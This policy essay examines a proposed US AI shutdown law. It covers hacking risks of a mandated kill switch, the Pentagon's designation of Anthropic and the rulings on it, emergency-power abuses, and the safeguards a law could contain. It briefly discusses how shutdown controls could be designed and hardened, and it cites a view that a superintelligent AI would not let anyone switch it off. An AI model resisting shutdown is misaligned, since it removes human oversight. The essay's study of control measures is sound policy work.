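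### Would a required switch help attackers?

O'Grady argues that a mandatory kill switch is a deliberate weakness that hackers will exploit. O'Grady's example is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data while guaranteeing the government a way to decrypt them. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw in it.

A more recent case involves wiretaps. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires phone companies to be able to carry out court-authorized wiretaps. In 2024 US officials found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several phone companies. In October the Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers may have had access to the wiretap systems. In November the FBI and CISA confirmed that the hackers had copied some information that law enforcement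 had requested under court orders.

Because of the wiretap law, every phone company had a system that a spy would want to find. The law may not have helped the hackers get in, since they also exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment.

Supporters of an AI switch can reply that developers already have these controls. Anthropic and OpenAI shut down models in the summer of 2026 although no law required a switch, and a hacker could have tried to break into the controls they used. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain such controls but would not give DHS a direct connection to them. Someone who breaks into a wiretap system can also listen secretly for months, whereas users of a popular model will notice within minutes if someone shuts it down, and the company can restart it.

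That reply is mostly right, but it has two weaknesses. The wiretap law also leaves the controls with the companies, whose employees have to activate each wiretap, and Salt Typhoon still got in. A brief outage could be serious if banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, as O'Grady expects them to.

A mandate would add some risk. If CISA's rules led every developer to build similar controls, an attacker who learned to defeat one might be able to defeat others. Companies would also have to act on government messages, including lists of accounts to suspend, and an impostor could forge them. DHS had the same worry about SOP 303.

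Better design could reduce these risks. Congress could prohibit any direct government connection to the controls and require companies to confirm each order through a separate channel. A full shutdown could require approval from two employees, and each region could have its own credentials, so that one stolen password could not take the whole service offline. These checks might add several minutes to a shutdown. That is short compared with the hours Anthropic needed in June, but too long for an attack that spreads in seconds. For those attacks, the developer would need automatic controls that suspend only the suspicious agents, much as relays on the Texas grid disconnect only some circuits.

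## How could the power be abused, and which limits work?

Officials could abuse an AI shutdown power by punishing a company they dislike, stretching the definition of an emergency, renewing an order indefinitely, or acting in secret. The limits that have worked best on other emergency powers end an order unless someone outside the executive branch acts to continue it. Requirements to consult colleagues, write a finding, or consider milder measures have been much less effective.

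### Punishing a disfavored company

In early 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a category meant for suppliers that might compromise government computer systems. One federal court found the label was illegal retaliation for the company's speech. Another upheld a second version of the label under a different law.

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

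On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security.

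Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump attacked the company on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to the military. Under Secretary Emil Michael's four-page memo justifying the decision is dated March 2, and Hegseth did not sign the formal determination until March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

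The government argued that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might cut the military off. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

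Anthropic answered that it could not alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems. In the California case, the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could, and relied instead on the risk that the company might hide a change in a future version. That worry is reasonable, because no customer can fully inspect how an AI model works. But the government conceded that the risk applied equally to other developers' models, so the only difference was that it distrusted Anthropic.

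### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26, 17 days after the company sued, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27.

Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this because Anthropic had imposed the same two restrictions for two years, and during that time the department had given it a top secret clearance and praised its work. She also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, since it could easily have corrected the department's mistake about remote access.

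On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. It also held that the urgency justified acting before hearing the company's objections.

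The wording of the two statutes explains much of the difference. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 act covers "any person" who might "manipulate" one, and the majority decided that manipulation requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that a supplier could now count as a security risk for openly enforcing its contract. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent.

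The judges also reviewed different actions. Lin's case included the public announcements, which reached agencies and companies with no military work, and the evidence that those announcements were punishment is strong. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the department's own supply chain. That exclusion is easier to defend because a customer may drop a supplier over a contract term, though such a dispute is a weaker reason to call the supplier a security threat.

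On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request appeared to be pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed three major rulings since 2018 that had favored the executive.

Congress tried to prevent hasty designations by requiring the Secretary, under the statute in the California case, to consult other officials, notify Congress, and find in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth made that finding, but Lin saw nothing in the record about which measures he had considered. The D.C. Circuit accepted that a "clean break" let the department avoid the delay of examining each use of Claude. The AI Kill Switch Act's requirement that orders be proportionate could be just as weak, unless officials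 must name the milder measures they rejected and explain why.

The ruling also creates a problem for any law that requires an off switch. The D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's continuing influence over Claude's behavior as a security risk, while the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Congress should specify that maintaining a control required by law is not a reason to exclude a company.

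### Stretching the definition of an emergency

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to put tariffs on imports from most of the world. The act lets a President "regulate" importation during an emergency but does not mention tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that no earlier President had read it as allowing them.

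The ruling did limit emergency power, but slowly and only in part. By then, some of the tariffs had been in force for about a year, and importers had paid well over $100 billion. The Court decided only what the President could do in an emergency, and left open whether a decades-long trade deficit was one. The same day, Trump announced a new global tariff under a 1974 trade law, which limits such tariffs to 150 days unless Congress extends them.

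Judges are more comfortable checking an order against a list of permitted actions than deciding whether a danger is real. The D.C. Circuit examined the danger in the Campbell power plant case, but two weeks later another panel of the same court deferred much more to the Pentagon because the case involved national security. An AI shutdown order would probably look more like the Pentagon case, since the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue it after consulting the head of US intelligence. Congress therefore can't rely on courts to interpret a loosely worded trigger narrowly.

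### Renewing without end

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to stop emergencies from lasting forever. Each one ends after a year unless the President renews it, and each house of Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it. Yet about 50 were in force in 2025. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students took hostages at the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but Presidents have kept renewing the emergency.

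The yearly expiry fails as a limit because the President, who benefits from the power, can renew it alone. Congress originally had a strong check: both houses could end an emergency by simple majority, without the President's signature. *INS v. Chadha* removed that check in 1983, and probably removed the same check on Section 706's wire power. In 1985 Congress replaced it for emergencies with a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

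For more than 40 years, neither house voted on whether to end a national emergency. In 2019, Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution.

Congress can also avoid voting on whether to end an emergency. Under the act, a proposal to end one has to reach the floor within a fixed number of calendar days. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session would count as a calendar day for one of the tariff emergencies. This kept the deadline from arriving and spared members a difficult vote.

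The ARTICLE ONE Act, which Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced in 2019, would have ended an emergency after 30 days unless both houses voted to continue it, and would have required another vote for every yearly renewal. Members of both parties have supported similar bills, but none has become law. The 2019 bill also exempted most emergencies that rely on IEEPA, which make up the bulk of those in force, so it would not have affected the longest-running ones.

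An expiry date can work when Congress has to act to extend the power, though it can also end a useful power. In March 2020 Congress failed to agree to renew the part of the Patriot Act that let the FBI obtain business records in national security cases, so the FBI lost that authority for new investigations.

### Acting in secret

Since the 1950s the executive branch has drafted orders, called presidential emergency action documents, in advance for catastrophes such as a nuclear attack. It has never made a current one public. In 2022 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, published records about them it had obtained from George W. Bush's presidential library. Officials in that administration had reviewed at least one draft to carry out Section 706, the wartime power over communications. The records do not include the draft, so the public cannot tell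 whether officials believed it covered the internet.

Preparing orders in advance is sensible, because orders written during an attack are likely to be worse. But secrecy lets officials adopt a broad reading of an old law without giving courts or Congress a chance to object. DHS could easily do the same with AI by secretly writing shutdown orders in advance that treat ordinary software faults as a loss of control. To allow objections, DHS could give Congress its legal reasoning and keep only the targets and technical steps secret.

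Publicity alone rarely stops an abuse. The National Emergencies Act requires Presidents to publish their emergency declarations, so outsiders can count them, but this has not persuaded Presidents to end the emergencies. In the Anthropic case, public statements and a written memo mattered because a judge could use them as evidence.

### Which clauses should an AI law include?

**Automatic expiry and outside renewal** should go together, as in the 72-hour limit suggested earlier for orders that no judge has upheld. A court should decide on renewals for a single model, because the question is mostly factual and the company's competitors would lobby Congress. Congress should decide whether officials can keep a whole class of models offline for months. The law should also bar new orders based on the same facts. Otherwise, officials could avoid the deadline by issuing one order after another, as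 the Energy Department did at Campbell.

Officials should give the company written reasons with the order and publish a summary within a few days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Anthropic did not see the materials behind its designation until after it sued. Putting the reasons in writing before any lawsuit also makes them harder to change later.

**Equal treatment of similar models.** If officials shut down one model for an ability that three competitors' models also have, they should have to explain why they treated it differently. This rule would have been useful in June 2026, when Anthropic argued that less capable models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5. Requiring identical orders for similar models could backfire by leading officials to shut down all four, or to leave a dangerous one running while they studied the others. The law should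 therefore require only an explanation, due within days.

**A law could bar the government from using the power because of a company's speech or a contract dispute.** Under such a clause, the D.C. Circuit's finding that the Pentagon acted because of a contract term would have counted against the government. TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), filed in that case with other industry groups, argued that using security findings as a pretext in contract disagreements is already illegal. But criticizing the government should not make a company immune from shutdown. Lin's test handles this well. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial reason for an order, the government must prove that it would have issued the order anyway.

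**Inspectors general** investigate their own agencies and can find patterns that no single lawsuit would reveal. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had sent phone companies more than 700 letters that cited "exigent circumstances" to demand records, sometimes when there was no emergency. The FBI stopped using such letters, but the review came too late for the people whose records the FBI had already collected. Inspectors general also lack job security. Trump fired more than a dozen in January 2025, and a judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate those fired.

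An AI shutdown law should bar officials from using older powers to do the same thing. Otherwise, officials who found the new law inconvenient could go back to export letters. Congress tried a rule of this kind in 1978, when it made its new surveillance law and the criminal wiretap law the exclusive means of wiretapping inside the United States. After September 11, 2001, the Bush administration wiretapped without warrants anyway, arguing that Congress had implicitly permitted this by authorizing military force. In 2008 Congress added that any exception had to be explicit. An AI law should start with that stronger wording. The rule should also be narrow, so that the Commerce Department could still stop a company from sending model weights to a hostile government but could not use export law to take a hosted model offline at home.

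### Could the limits do more harm than good?

If an AI agent is spreading through hospital networks, a rule that delays the response by six hours could lead to deaths. Officials may also hesitate because they are unsure what the law allows. In August 2001, FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search the laptop of Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student later convicted of conspiring with the September 11 hijackers. FBI headquarters decided that the evidence was too weak for an intelligence warrant and never asked a court for one. The search might not have prevented the attacks, but the case shows that a legal standard can keep officials from even asking a judge.

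Most of the clauses above would add little or no delay, because they apply after the order.

| Clause | Delay before the first order | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry, with renewal by a court or Congress | None | A new order on slightly different grounds |
| Written public reasons | Minutes for a short statement | Vague wording, or too much secrecy |
| Equal treatment | None if the explanation can follow | Calling the other models different |
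| Bar on speech and contract disputes | None | Giving another reason |
| Inspector general's review | None | Firing the inspector general or withholding records |
| Rule on older powers | None, unless the new power does not cover the danger | Claiming that another law allows the action |

The fear of lawsuits is also somewhat exaggerated. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The order stayed in force for the 206 days between Hegseth's determination and the ruling. Lin moved faster, but the evidence before her was thin. An official with specific evidence of a danger has less to fear from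 a judge in the first week. Congress could further reduce officials' hesitation by setting a clear, modest standard for a short first order and protecting them from personal lawsuits if they act in good faith.

Some critics would reject any shutdown power, however carefully Congress limited it. Their best evidence is the Anthropic designation, where Lin found retaliation even though the Pentagon had to follow a list of safeguards. O'Grady also objects that a mandatory switch gives hackers a target. But the government could still use export letters if the bill failed, so opponents would also need Congress or a court to block those.

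Others think a power like this is far too weak. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop its development worldwide. If they are right, a shutdown order issued after an incident would be too late, because such a system would not let anyone switch it off. Their argument supports controls on training and on computer chips, which an emergency shutdown law does not provide. It does not justify dropping the limits on punishing critics or renewing orders indefinitely, since neither abuse would make a dangerous system easier to stop.
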